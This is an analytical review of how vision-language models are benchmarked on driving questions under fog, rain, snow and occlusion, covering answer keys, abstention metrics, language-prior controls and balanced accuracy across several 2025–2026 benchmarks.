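Overall, the 23 models rank similarly on the synthetic and natural videos. The same four Qwen models take the top four places on both, and the smallest Ovis2.5 model comes last on both. Training one model on the synthetic videos also raised its accuracy on the natural ones, so the two kinds of degradation have something in common.

When two models' scores are closer, their ranking can reverse between synthetic and natural conditions. Google's Gemma 4-31B is ahead of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-32B in all four synthetic driving conditions and behind it in all four natural ones.

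| Condition | Gemma, synthetic | Cosmos, synthetic | Gemma, natural | Cosmos, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.8% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Snow | 68.8% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| Night | 74.7% | 67.9% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 73.1% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 87.3% |

*Accuracy over all three question levels.*

The clean twins suggest that the scenes themselves explain part of the results, so the results alone don't show that the synthetic weather is unrealistic. Adding each model's loss back to its degraded score shows that Gemma was already about 2 to 4 points ahead on the clean versions of these accident videos, so roughly half of its lead had nothing to do with weather. Cosmos-Reason2 may likewise have been ahead on the natural scenes in any weather, but those clips have no clean twins, so this can't be checked.

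A difference in the number of frames or pixels each model receives doesn't seem to explain the reversal either, because Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B follow the same rules for both and their ranking still reverses. Qwen3-VL leads by 1.9 to 4.3 points in the synthetic driving conditions and trails by 2.2 to 6.8 in the natural ones. Cosmos-Reason2 also trails InternVL3.5-38B and MiniCPM-V 4.5 in the synthetic conditions and overtakes them in the natural ones. Because Cosmos-Reason2 is common to all these reversals, the most likely explanation is that something about it suits the natural clips, perhaps training on similar road footage. He, Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a broader shift between the two sets, because the scenes and questions differ as well as the weather.

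A tester who relies on synthetic footage alone can therefore choose the wrong model when two models score only a few points apart. Synthetic footage is still better than real footage for finding out whether fog caused a particular wrong answer.

### Why fog looks easier than rain

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score on the natural set, at 87.8%. It scores 94.0% in fog, 86.9% in snow, 86.5% at night and 86.3% in rain. The high fog score may reflect easier questions rather than easier driving conditions, which would also explain why all 30 models tested on the natural clips score higher in fog than in rain. Some fog clips may also be only slightly degraded, because GRAPE-Bench counts haze as fog. On the synthetic set, where each video has a clean version, fog and rain lower scores by almost the same amount.

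Accuracy on degraded footage can mislead on its own because it depends on both how hard the questions were to begin with and how much difficulty the degradation added. In the synthetic results, models score similarly under glass occlusion (60.6%) and in rain (63.2%), but their clean scores on the same questions were 80.8% and 72.0%. Glass occlusion therefore lowered accuracy by 20.2 points, more than twice the 8.8-point drop in rain.

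Even the losses aren't strictly comparable, because GRAPE-Bench applies each effect to different videos. A loss also depends on what the questions require. When Mammen and colleagues added glare to images from French driving-theory tests, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy went from 55.8% to 56.4%. On questions about counting and locating objects around a car, the same kind of glare lowered it from 42.1% to 29.5%. To rank conditions fairly, a tester has to apply all of them to the same clips with the same questions.

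The sample is also small. The natural fog clips have 300 questions in total, so GPT-5.6 Sol's one-point lead in fog over Kimi K3, the best open model, is a difference of three answers.

Natural footage can't show exactly the same scene in different weather, but carefully chosen clips still allow a useful comparison. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) introduces AWDB, a set of 509 dashcam-style clips with human annotations, sorted into four groups: snow with a hazardous event, snow without one, a hazard without snow, and neither. A tester can compare how well a model detects hazards with and without snow, and check whether snow alone makes it report hazards. The clips in the four groups still differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than one between clean and degraded versions of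 the same scene.

The models recognised winter weather with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99. Their accuracy at detecting accidents ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, and 0.51 is little better than chance if about half the clips contain an accident. A model that recognises snow may therefore still miss a crash. Awad and colleagues ran the models at one and at five frames a second, and the higher rate generally improved the answers. An accident can be over in a second or two, so sampling only one frame a second may have caused some of the misses at that rate.

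### The hardest questions are not the most important

The choice of questions can also make a test set's results misleading. In one rainy clip from GRAPE-Bench, 90% of the models failed to count the vehicles waiting on the left at the start. The question of whether the car had stopped for a red light was much easier, and its answer matters far more to a driver.

He, Zhang and colleagues checked this pattern by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to rate the safety relevance of all 1,716 natural questions from 0 to 100. The average was 73.0 at level 1, 64.9 at level 2 and 51.5 at level 3. GPT-6 Sol gave higher ratings but ranked the questions in nearly the same order. Both raters are language models that read only the question and the answer options, so their agreement doesn't prove the ratings match real crash risk. The decline is plausible, though, because a driver needs to notice a red light but seldom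 needs an exact count.

An overall score can therefore rank the wrong model first. On the natural set, Kimi K3 beats Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 85.4% to 83.2% overall, but trails it by 86.7% to 89.5% on the simple level 1 questions. Level 1 also had the largest average loss from degradation in 11 of the 12 synthetic conditions, reaching 27.1 points under glass occlusion. This may be partly because level 3 scores were lower on clean video and had less room to fall.

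GRAPE-Bench classes only 80 of its 1,716 natural questions, fewer than 5%, as planning questions, which concern the next move. Someone investigating wrong turns would have to write more of them. In the natural set, an annotator can set a cut-off time so that the model receives the video only up to that moment. This is worth copying for planning questions, because without a cut-off the footage may show what the car did next.

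### A recipe for a test set

1. Choose the clips before running any model on them, from the same kind of vehicle and place as the error under investigation. Cut each clip just before the decision and ask about the next action.

2. Balance the correct answers. GRAPE-Bench's natural set has A, B, C and D correct equally often, which stops a model from gaining by favouring one letter. For wrong turns, "left", "right" and "go ahead" also need to be correct equally often, or a model can gain by favouring one direction.

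3. Apply every condition to every clip, at three or more strengths, and keep the clean version. Give the model the same frame numbers each time, and pass the clean version through the same software.

4. Use distance when adding fog, and record the visibility and the contrast threshold. Keep dirt fixed to the lens, and let scene occluders move as the camera passes them. Make one version that hides the cue and another that hides an equally large area elsewhere.

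5. Use a few hundred separate source clips. If 25% of answers go from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, the net loss of 18 points has a margin of error of about 5 points with 400 clips and about 11 with 100. Several questions about one clip add less information than the same number of questions about different clips.

6. Add natural clips in the same kind of weather, along with clear-weather clips from the same roads. Report their accuracy separately from the synthetic losses, and check whether the wrong turns found in synthetic fog also occur in real fog.

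## Deciding what the correct answer is when the view is degraded

Benchmarks that add fog or an occluder to a clip usually keep the answer from the clean version. In GRAPE-Bench's synthetic set, He, Zhang and colleagues use the same question, options and reference answer for both versions. PVRBench takes its answers from the two collections that supplied its videos. Reusing the clean answer saves a lot of annotation, and for many questions that answer is still correct. For others, scoring against it marks a sensible answer wrong or rewards a guess.

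In a hypothetical test, a tester adds thick fog to a set of clips and asks 100 questions about them. The right answer stays the same for 60 questions, changes for 25 (for instance, because the car should now slow down), and is impossible to tell from the foggy frames for the other 15. If the answer key was written for the original clips, a model that handles all 100 questions perfectly scores only 60%, so it appears to have lost 40 points. A model that always gives the original answer scores 100%, even though it chooses the wrong action in 25 cases and makes an unsupported claim in 15.

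### Three kinds of question

Fog leaves some correct answers unchanged. A road has the same layout in any weather, so if it continues straight and enough of it is visible, "go ahead" is still right and "turn left" is still wrong.

Other answers should change, because the question is about what to do in the current conditions. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* includes such questions about headlights, speed and overtaking, and pairs clear scenes with versions re-rendered in fog, rain and snow. If the right answer differs between the clear and foggy versions, a model that gives the same answer to both is wrong on at least one. A changed answer may also be wrong, so the paper's sensitivity score, which counts any change, doesn't measure correctness.

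Testers need a written rule for when poor visibility changes the correct answer. For speed, one reasonable rule is that the car must be able to stop within the distance at which an obstacle becomes visible. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at v metres per second needs 1.5v + v²/10 metres to stop. At 50 km/h, that is about 40 metres. If obstacles become visible at 60 metres, the car can keep its speed. If they become visible only at 25 metres, it has to slow to 36 km/h.

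Degradation makes a third group of questions unanswerable. Suppose a tester pastes a parked van into a clip and it covers a pedestrian in every frame. The answer key for the original clip still has "yes" for whether a pedestrian is there, but a model that receives only the edited frames could answer correctly only by guessing.

The same question can move between groups as the fog thickens. A person might still read a sign 50 metres away when visibility is 100 metres. When visibility is 40 metres, as defined by the 2% threshold, a difference of 100 brightness levels on the sign shrinks to less than one level, which ordinary video can't reliably store. Testers therefore have to sort each clip at each strength of degradation, because the question's wording doesn't determine its group.

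The claim that a model went wrong "despite correct visual cues" is justified only if the frames it received contained enough evidence for the right answer and that answer is still right for the degraded scene. In the PVRBench picture with an occluder, waiting might have been better than "Go Ahead" if the occluder covered the whole path. "Turn Left" would still be a bad answer, but an unsupported guess rather than a failure to use visible cues.

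### How to sort the questions

The answerability check that He and colleagues describe is for training examples, not for PVRBench's test questions. It prompts the model being trained to judge whether the masked video contains enough information for a reliable answer. A model that misses a faint cue will probably judge the question unanswerable, and an overconfident model will judge a question answerable when it isn't. The judge therefore has the same weaknesses that the tester is trying to find.

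People are better judges if they work from the degraded footage. For GRAPE-Bench's natural set, annotators inspected the real bad-weather clips while preparing the questions and left out those they considered unsuitable. Most of the answers should therefore be recoverable, but the set may also be easier than unfiltered bad-weather footage.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) uses a stricter human check for its benchmark, DriveAnswer. Each question has a complete version, with enough evidence to answer it, and a reduced version, without enough. For 120 questions, a reviewer looked at the images available to the model and decided whether they allowed a confident answer. The reviewer also had to be able to explain the evidence in their own words. The reviewer agreed that the evidence was sufficient in 117 of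 the 120 complete versions and insufficient in 117 of the 120 reduced ones, so at least 114 questions passed both checks.

A tester can adapt this method to fog and occlusion:

1. Write down what evidence the answer requires before looking at the degraded clip. For "go ahead or turn left?", this might be the route instruction, the course of the road and any barrier across it.

2. Give at least three people only the degraded frames, at the same number and resolution as the model receives. They should not have seen the clean clip, and "cannot tell" should be one of their options.

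3. Ask each person to point to the evidence. If three people guess among three directions, all three pick the right one only about 4% of the time. But if they all assume that roads usually continue straight, they can agree on "go ahead" without any evidence.

4. Have other people answer the same question from the clean clip. For questions about actions, give both groups the same written driving rules.

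5. Compare the two sets of answers. If they match and the evidence is visible, keep the clean answer. If they differ because the conditions call for a different action, write a new answer. If the people with the degraded frames can't find the evidence, mark the question unanswerable.

6. Report disputed clips as a separate group. Dropping them would remove many of the borderline cases in which models are most likely to differ.

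Human eyesight is an imperfect standard because a model might detect a brightness difference too faint for a person to notice. A tester can check this by replacing the faint cue with plain fog and rerunning the model. If its accuracy falls, the model was probably using a cue that the reviewers had missed.

### DriveAnswer: the same question with and without the evidence

DriveAnswer has 20,151 questions about scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of multi-camera driving recordings. Questions come in a complete and a reduced version, both about the same fact in the same scene. For "Is the pedestrian stationary or moving?", the complete version includes frames from several moments, while the reduced version keeps only one, which is not enough to establish movement. The right response to the reduced version is to abstain.

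The questions fall into seven families. Six are about the scene, such as where a vehicle is relative to the car, how it relates to a lane or crossing, or whether another camera shows something the main view doesn't. The seventh is about driving decisions, and Nguyen and colleagues evaluate it separately.

To decide whether the evidence is sufficient, Nguyen and colleagues list every piece of evidence that a question requires. They classify each piece as supported, partial, ambiguous or unavailable in the images. The evidence is sufficient only if every piece is supported. Partial occlusion therefore doesn't always call for abstention, since the images may still clearly show that a half-hidden car is in the left lane.

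Conversely, a question can be unanswerable even when the objects it asks about are visible. In about 60% of the reduced versions, all of those objects are still visible, but an earlier moment, another view or the relation between two objects is missing. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a strict rule that used the dataset's visibility records to decide when to answer. It responded correctly to both versions of only 43.9% of questions. A tester who checks only whether the pedestrian is in the picture would make many of the same mistakes.

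Three of the benchmark's measures are useful for any test with degraded video:

- Pair success means that the model answers the complete version correctly and abstains on the reduced version of the same question.
- Unsupported commitment means that the model answers the reduced version at all, even if the answer happens to be right.
- Unnecessary abstention means that the model declines to answer the complete version.

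In this invented example, a model has to answer 100 questions like "Is the cyclist moving?", where the right answer is "moving". The table leaves out rarer combinations.

| Answer with four frames | Answer with one frame | Outcome | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Cannot tell | Pair success | 45 |
| Moving | Moving | Unsupported commitment | 25 |
| Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Unnecessary abstention | 10 |
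| Stationary | Cannot tell | Wrong answer despite sufficient evidence | 20 |

*Invented figures for one model.*

With four frames, the model is right on 70 of the 100 questions. With one frame, it would score 25 points under the usual answer key, all for unsupported answers. It would get no points for the 45 questions it handled correctly in both versions.

### How five models did

Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models on 2,830 scene questions without training them on the task (a zero-shot test), and asked each model to draw a box around every object that the answer depends on. A box is correct if its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. The last column of the table gives the share of questions with both pair success and a correct box for every required object.

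| Model | Correct with sufficient evidence | Unsupported commitment | Unnecessary abstention | Pair success | Pair success and all objects located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31% | 30.42% | 6.54% | 44.35% | 21.55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81% | 50.74% | 11.77% | 17.42% | 7.49% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44% | 55.94% | 13.18% | 13.71% | 0.04% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64% | 58.98% | 17.39% | 14.13% | 0.00% |
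| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47% | 70.64% | 6.64% | 8.62% | 0.00% |

*Zero-shot results on DriveAnswer's six families of scene questions.*

The best model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly answers about two-thirds of the questions when the evidence is sufficient. It both answers correctly and abstains when it should on fewer than half of the questions, and it does both and locates everything on only about a fifth. Even the last result doesn't prove that the model based its answers on the right objects, because Nguyen and colleagues asked for the boxes in a separate request.

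InternVL3.5, Molmo2-ER and LLaVA-OneVision were right 76% to 84% of the time about whether an object was present, but the last column shows that almost none of their boxes overlapped enough with the reference. These models may be bad at locating objects, or they may write box coordinates in a format that the scoring software misreads. Drawing a few of their boxes on the images would show which.

The averages also hide large differences between question types. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time with sufficient evidence. When the frames didn't show whether something was moving, it almost always answered anyway, abstaining on only 1.7% of the reduced versions. On questions about whether another camera reveals a hidden object, it abstained on every reduced version but also on 48% of the complete ones. Instructing the model to answer less often might help with the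 motion questions, but it would probably make the model abstain on even more of the complete versions of the camera questions.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed every image but left the question and the camera and time labels, Gemma declined to answer more than 96% of the time. It gives unsupported answers mainly when it has some relevant images but not enough of them, which is also the usual situation in fog or behind an occluder.

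DriveAnswer's reduced versions withhold camera views or moments and leave the remaining frames without added blur or fog, so they don't test fog itself. They resemble cases where an object stays completely hidden or an event falls between two sampled frames. In fog, the model receives every frame and the cue fades gradually. A missing view may also be easier to notice than fog, because DriveAnswer labels each image with its camera and time, and fog leaves those labels unchanged. A model could do well on DriveAnswer and still make unsupported claims about a foggy road.

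The results also cover only fairly small models, since the four with a stated size have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larger current models may abstain more reliably. Training on these pairs raised pair success above 80% for both Gemma and Qwen.

### What models report about visibility in real fog, rain and snow

A more direct test is to ask a model how well a sensor shows a particular object. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with recordings from real roads in fog, rain, sleet and snow, plus normal weather for comparison. The test set has about 13,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model receives a camera image and two overhead views, one from laser-scanner (LiDAR) data and one from radar. Some questions ask whether an object is fully, partly or not at all observable with one of these sensors. Others ask where the risk is, whether a proposed path is safe, or what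 cautious action to take.

| Model | Observability, all sensors | Observability, camera | Finding the risk | Judging a path | Cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.5% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 48.8% | 53.3% | 54.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.3% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 52.2% | 94.7% |
| ReCogDrive | 35.3% | 43.9% | 52.5% | 66.1% | 96.3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12.2% | 26.7% | 56.8% | 42.5% | 99.6% |

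*Accuracy of five of the fourteen existing models on ObsDriveBench.*

If the answer options are the three levels of observability, guessing would score about 33%, so most models are not far above chance at judging what a sensor shows. They do better with the camera than with all sensors together, which is unsurprising for models trained mostly on ordinary images. The camera figures are also the most relevant to a system that relies only on video.

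In Yan and colleagues' results, seven of ten existing models judge observability better in at least one kind of bad weather than in normal weather, although the paper says most models do best in normal weather. This count excludes an eleventh model whose five figures are exactly the same as another's, which looks like a copying error. GPT-5 scores 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet, and Gemini-3.1-Pro is slightly better in fog than in normal weather. The models' weakness at this task therefore isn't specific to bad weather.

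Two language models wrote the first version of the labels and Gemini-3.1-Pro revised it, so Gemini's lead may partly reflect agreement with its own judgments. People with doctoral-level training then checked the questions and passed 99.96% of those on observability, but they also had the radar and LiDAR views, the recorded positions of objects and the path the car took. Someone who already knows where a car is will find it more easily in a foggy image. The high pass rate therefore doesn't show that a person with only the camera image would agree with the labels.

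### A moving vehicle cannot abstain

"Cannot tell" is the right answer to "Is there a pedestrian behind the van?" when the van blocks the view. There is good reason not to make it the right answer to "What should the car do next?", because a car travelling at 50 km/h will do something whether or not the model answers.

The questions of what is there and what the car should do can have different answers because some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian is behind a van. The best guess is that nobody is there, and the justified answer is "cannot tell". If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, and slowing down would prevent the collision, the car should slow down whenever the chance is above 0.01%. The answer key for the action should therefore be "slow down", even though there probably isn't a pedestrian.

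DriveAnswer's decision questions don't make this distinction. The model chooses between PROCEED, SLOW and STOP, and the correct response to the reduced version is again to abstain. Four of the five models never abstained and so had zero pair success, while LLaVA-OneVision succeeded on one question out of 161. But the measure counts both SLOW and PROCEED as unsupported commitments, and on a real road, slowing down would often be the sensible response to missing evidence. Zero pair success therefore doesn't show that a model would drive dangerously.

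The models also did badly on the complete versions, where abstention isn't the issue. Their accuracy ranged from 6% for Molmo2-ER to 63% for InternVL3.5-8B. Always answering SLOW would score 77.02%, because SLOW is the right answer to 124 of the 161 questions. But that strategy would miss all 27 cases where the car should stop, and would slow down needlessly in the 10 where it should proceed. If the three actions are weighted equally, its average accuracy is only 33.33%, the same as always choosing either of the other two.

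The reference actions are partly a matter of policy, because they come from written rules with fixed distances, such as 8 metres for stopping and 20 metres for slowing. In a manual check of 60 decisions, the reviewer disagreed with three, all labelled SLOW. The rules also use frames from after the decision, so the reference actions reflect hindsight rather than what a driver could have known at the time.

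ObsDriveBench has the opposite problem with caution. Most of the models choose the right cautious action more than 90% of the time, but many are right only about 50% of the time when finding the risk or judging whether a path is safe. Alpamayo-1.5 chooses the right cautious action 99.6% of the time but is right about observability only 12.2% of the time, so its caution can't depend much on correctly judging what the sensors show. If the most cautious option is nearly always the right one, as the task description suggests, a model could score almost perfectly by always choosing it, whatever the sensor input.

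A car that brakes for every patch of mist holds up traffic and may be hit from behind, so a test of actions needs both clips where the car should slow down or stop and clips where it should proceed, including some in light fog. Testers should report how often the model is needlessly cautious separately from how often it proceeds without enough evidence, and they need a reasonable number of clips for each. DriveAnswer's test set has only 10 PROCEED questions, so a single answer changes the rate of needless caution by 10 percentage points.

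## Testing whether the answer depends on the video at all

A model that gives a default answer, or guesses from the wording of the question, seems unaffected by fog because it wasn't using the video. A tester should therefore check that the video affects the answer before looking for the stage at which a wrong turn arose. Five controls help with this check.

| Control | Result that points to a language prior or default answer |
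|---|---|
| Remove the images | Most answers stay the same |
| Swap the weather in the same scene | The answer stays the same where the right answer changes |
| Negate the question | The model gives the same answer to the question and its opposite |
| Shuffle the options | The model keeps choosing the same letter |
| Compare with the commonest answer | The model does no better than always giving that answer |

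### Remove the images

Xie and colleagues released the DriveBench benchmark in January 2025 and presented it at the computer-vision conference ICCV 2025. It tests 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of degradation, and all-black images, which leave the model only the text of the question. The questions cover 200 moments from DriveLM, a widely used set of driving questions, and by default the models receive single images instead of video.

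In one group of 200 questions, the model must say whether a particular road user is going ahead, turning left or turning right.

| | Clean | Fog | Dirt on lens | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 61.0% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| InternVL2 8B | 56.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 44.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
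| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

*Accuracy on DriveBench's questions about how a road user is moving.*

GPT-4o is as accurate with a black image as with a clean one. In fog, people's accuracy falls to the level of guessing among three options, while GPT-4o's rises by two points. The human figures come from only 15 scenes, but a fall from 14 right answers to 5 is too large to be luck. If people can't answer from the foggy images, GPT-4o probably can't either, and is more likely giving answers it would have given whatever the image showed. Equal accuracy doesn't prove this, since the model could be right about different questions each time, so a tester should also count how many answers stay the same.

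LLaVA-1.5 scores exactly 50.0% in all 17 settings because it always answers "Going Ahead", so that must be the right answer to half of the questions. Xie and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, at about 33%, but 50% is the fairer baseline because a model can reach it without using the images. With clean images, GPT-4o scores only nine points above that baseline.

A large fall is harder to interpret. Without images, InternVL2 drops to 23.5% and Phi-3 to 17.5%, both well below chance. Many of their replies were probably refusals, or text that the scoring software couldn't match to an option. Refusing is the right response to a black image, but it doesn't show that a model uses the images it does get. The same model may still give a default answer when the frame is foggy. Substituting a clip from a different scene is a stricter control, because the input then gives no sign that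 the evidence is missing.

The result also depends on how the images are removed. Xie and colleagues tested DriveLM-Agent, a model fine-tuned on DriveLM, on the original questions about how road users move. It scored 95.6% with clean images, 64.9% with black ones, and 90.7% when they set the vision encoder's output to zero. The small drop from zeroing the output suggests that the images contributed only about 5 points, and that most of the 31-point drop with black images came from the black frames disrupting the model. The model did depend on the images for questions about the car's own future movement, where zeroing the output lowered its score from 58.8% to 35.9%.

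To be informative, the control also needs a clean score well above guessing. On DriveBench's four-option questions about the car's own movement, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean images and 24.0% with no images. Guessing would score about 25%, so the small drop doesn't show whether GPT-4o used the images.

The text of a question may contain clues to the answer even without images. DriveBench identifies each road user by camera and pixel position, and an object near the centre of the front camera is probably a car going ahead. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 56.5% without images, and Xie and colleagues suggest that it guessed from these positions. Drawing a box around the object in the image, instead of giving its position in the text, would remove the clue.

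Some systems receive far more information in the text prompt. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports 96% accuracy under severe visual corruption, but the prompt also lists objects in the scene from the dataset's annotations, with each object's type, distance and often whether it is moving. Such a system could score highly in bad weather even if it sees poorly, and removing only the images would leave many of the answers in the prompt. Testers should list every input, including speed and navigation instructions, and remove them one at a time.

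### Swap the weather

The next three controls keep the images or change only the text. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* applies two of them, weather swaps and negation, to six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models answer yes/no questions from a driver's point of view, such as whether to turn on the headlights. For the weather swaps, software adds fog, rain and snow to 24 clear daytime scenes.

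| Model | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | Changed by weather | Changed by rewording | Right when negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 76.0% | 46.5% | 13.4% | 20.0% | 36.6% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 43.8% | 85.8% | 28.1% | 21.5% | 43.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 67.8% | 65.8% | 39.3% | 19.1% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.8% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 13.2% | 73.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 85.8% | 67.4% | 27.9% | 12.9% | 52.2% |
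| LLaVA-OV 8B | 74.5% | 81.5% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 44.2% |

*Results on questions about bad weather. "Changed by rewording" is 100% minus the published consistency between paraphrases.*

Moondream's answers changed in only 13.4% of the weather swaps, compared with 39.3% for PaliGemma. The paper treats a low rate as a sign that a model relies on learned habits, which is plausible for Moondream. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed Moondream's answer about 20% of the time, so the wording seems to have affected it more than the weather did. The comparison is rough because the reworded questions cover more scenes than the weather swaps.

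However, the change rate is a badly flawed measure of whether a model uses the video, because it counts wrong changes as well as right ones. A program that answered by tossing a coin would change its answer in 50% of swaps and so appear more sensitive to the weather than all six models.

The change rate also has no target value, because some answers should change with the weather and others should not. Suppose the right answer changes in 40 of 100 swaps. One model changes to the new right answer in 30 of those 40 and changes no other answers. Another changes its answer only in 30 of the 60 swaps where it should have stayed the same. Both have a change rate of 30%, though only the first model's changes are correct. Two rates would tell them apart: how often a model changes to the new right answer when it should (75% for the first model, 0% for the second), and how often it changes when it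 shouldn't (0% and 50%).

The published rates also have smaller problems. InternVL3's overall rate of 27.9% is lower than each of its rates for fog, rain and snow, so it can't be their average. An image generator made the snowy versions, and it may have altered more than the weather. Testers should look at the swapped images before treating a changed or unchanged answer as the model's error.

A model may detect bad weather even if its answer doesn't change. When Xie and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 what kind of degradation an image had, it was right in 69.7% of the weather cases, but it answered "Going Ahead" to every question about movement. Naming the degradation in the question didn't change its accuracy in fog but lowered GPT-4o's by nine points. Xie and colleagues also found that models given this information more often answered that they couldn't tell. Apparently,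 some models detect fog, but it affects their answers only when the question mentions it.

### Negate the question

If the right answer to "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" is "yes", the right answer to "Should the driver leave the headlights off?" is "no". A model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one question in each such pair right, so it scores 50%.

But a model can also fail this test because it overlooks the word "not". It then gives the same answer to both versions of a question and gets exactly one of them right. Moondream scored 60.1% on the original questions, so overlooking every "not" would have given it about 40% on the negated ones. It scored 36.6%, which is close to that. LLaVA-OV scored 78.3% on the originals, so the same mistake would have given it about 22%. It scored 44.2%, which suggests that it took the negation into account only some of the time.

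Five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2% on negated weather questions. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73.4%, nearly as high as its 76.2% on the original questions. On a second set of questions, about the positions and movements of road users in nuScenes scenes, Qwen2.5-VL scored only 56.8%, and the other five scored between 40.6% and 54.0%.

A low score on negated questions is weak evidence that a model gives a default answer, because a model that recognized everything in the scene but ignored every "not" would score 0%. To distinguish the two, a tester can ask the same question about different scenes. If the answer never changes, the model has a default. If the answers change correctly with the scene except when the question contains "not", the model is using the images but misreading the question.

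### Shuffle the options

In a multiple-choice test, a model may default to a letter instead of an action. A tester can check for this by asking each question several times with the options in a different order. With "left", "right" and "go ahead", three runs are enough to put every option at each letter once.

A model that always picks A will choose a different direction in each run and score exactly 33%. If it picks "left" each time, whichever letter that is, the order of the options isn't the cause, but the model may still default to "left" whatever the video shows. If the answer follows neither a letter nor a direction, the model probably assigns the options almost equal probability, and a small change in the fog could change its answer.

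*Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a reliable driving assistant gives consistent answers derived from what it has observed. The answers' basis in observation is essential because a model can easily be consistent without using the visual input. LLaVA-1.5, for example, is perfectly consistent on DriveBench's movement questions.

### Compare with the commonest answer

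The last control needs no new runs of the model. In DriveLM's validation set, always answering "Going Straight" gives the right steering answer for 628 of 799 questions about the car's own movement, or 78.6%. The car is standing still in 135 of those 628. The full answers also include speed, so the 78.6% applies only when a tester scores steering alone.

A model that always gives that answer scores 78.6% in any weather, and even with no video. Because its score doesn't drop when the video is degraded, a tester could easily mistake it for a perfectly robust model.

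Balanced accuracy exposes this. It is the average of the accuracies for each correct answer, so 73 left turns count as much as 628 straight stretches. The table compares the default model with an invented model that uses the video.

| | Always "Going Straight", any weather | Uses the video, clean | Uses the video, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (73 questions) | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Straight (628 questions) | 100% | 85% | 80% |
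| Right (98 questions) | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 78.6% | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 33.3% | 81.7% | 66.7% |

*The numbers of questions are DriveLM's, with slight turns counted as turns. The rates for the model that uses the video are invented.*

In fog, the model that doesn't use the video is about three points more accurate than the other model. But its balanced accuracy is half as high, because it misses every turn.

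Real models show a similar pattern in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*. Judging by the published figures, the correct answer to about three-quarters of its nuScenes questions is "no", so always answering "no" would score about 75%, higher than five of the six models. Qwen2.5-VL scores 78.8% on these questions and InternVL3 scores 72.1%, but Qwen2.5-VL is right on only 51.3% of the questions whose answer is "yes". Both models have a balanced accuracy of about 70%, so Qwen2.5-VL's lead comes from the large share of "no" questions.

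Balanced accuracy can still hide a bias, because it averages the accuracies for the different answers. On the weather questions, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both have an ordinary accuracy of 66.7%, and their balanced accuracies differ by only two points. But PaliGemma is about equally accurate on both answers, while SmolVLM is right on 85.8% of the "no" questions and only 43.8% of the "yes" questions. The paper defines the affirmation gap as the accuracy on "yes" questions minus the accuracy on "no" questions. It is −42.0 points for SmolVLM, which is biased towards "no", and +29.5 points for Moondream, which is biased towards "yes". Testers should report the accuracy for each answer alongside the average.

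Whether a bias is dangerous depends on how the question is worded. A model that leans towards "yes" will brake too often if the question is "Should the car stop?" and too rarely if it is "Is it safe to continue?". A model's bias can also vary between sets of questions. SmolVLM's gap is −42.0 points on weather questions but only −3.2 points on a set of questions about junctions.

An uneven mix of correct answers can also make one condition look easier than another. All six models scored higher on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, with Moondream scoring 80.2% at night and 36.6% in clear daytime. The paper's explanation is that "yes" is more often correct at night, for example when the question is about headlights. That fits Moondream's results, but SmolVLM tends to answer "no" and also did better at night, so this can't be the whole explanation.

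### Why a language model is an unreliable judge

These comparisons are valid only if the scoring is sound. Researchers often use a language model to score open-ended answers. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to rate answers in DriveBench from 0 to 100. On planning questions, GPT-4o averaged 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with degraded ones and 73.2 with none, so removing the clean images lowered its score by only 2.6 points.

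In one example published by Xie and colleagues, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL had to say how the car should respond to an object behind it and to the left. With the image, it mistook the object for a stop sign, advised stopping and scored 43 points. Without the image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, advised slowing down or stopping, and scored 77. The advice was nearly the same in both cases and wrong in both, since the car should have kept going at the same speed.

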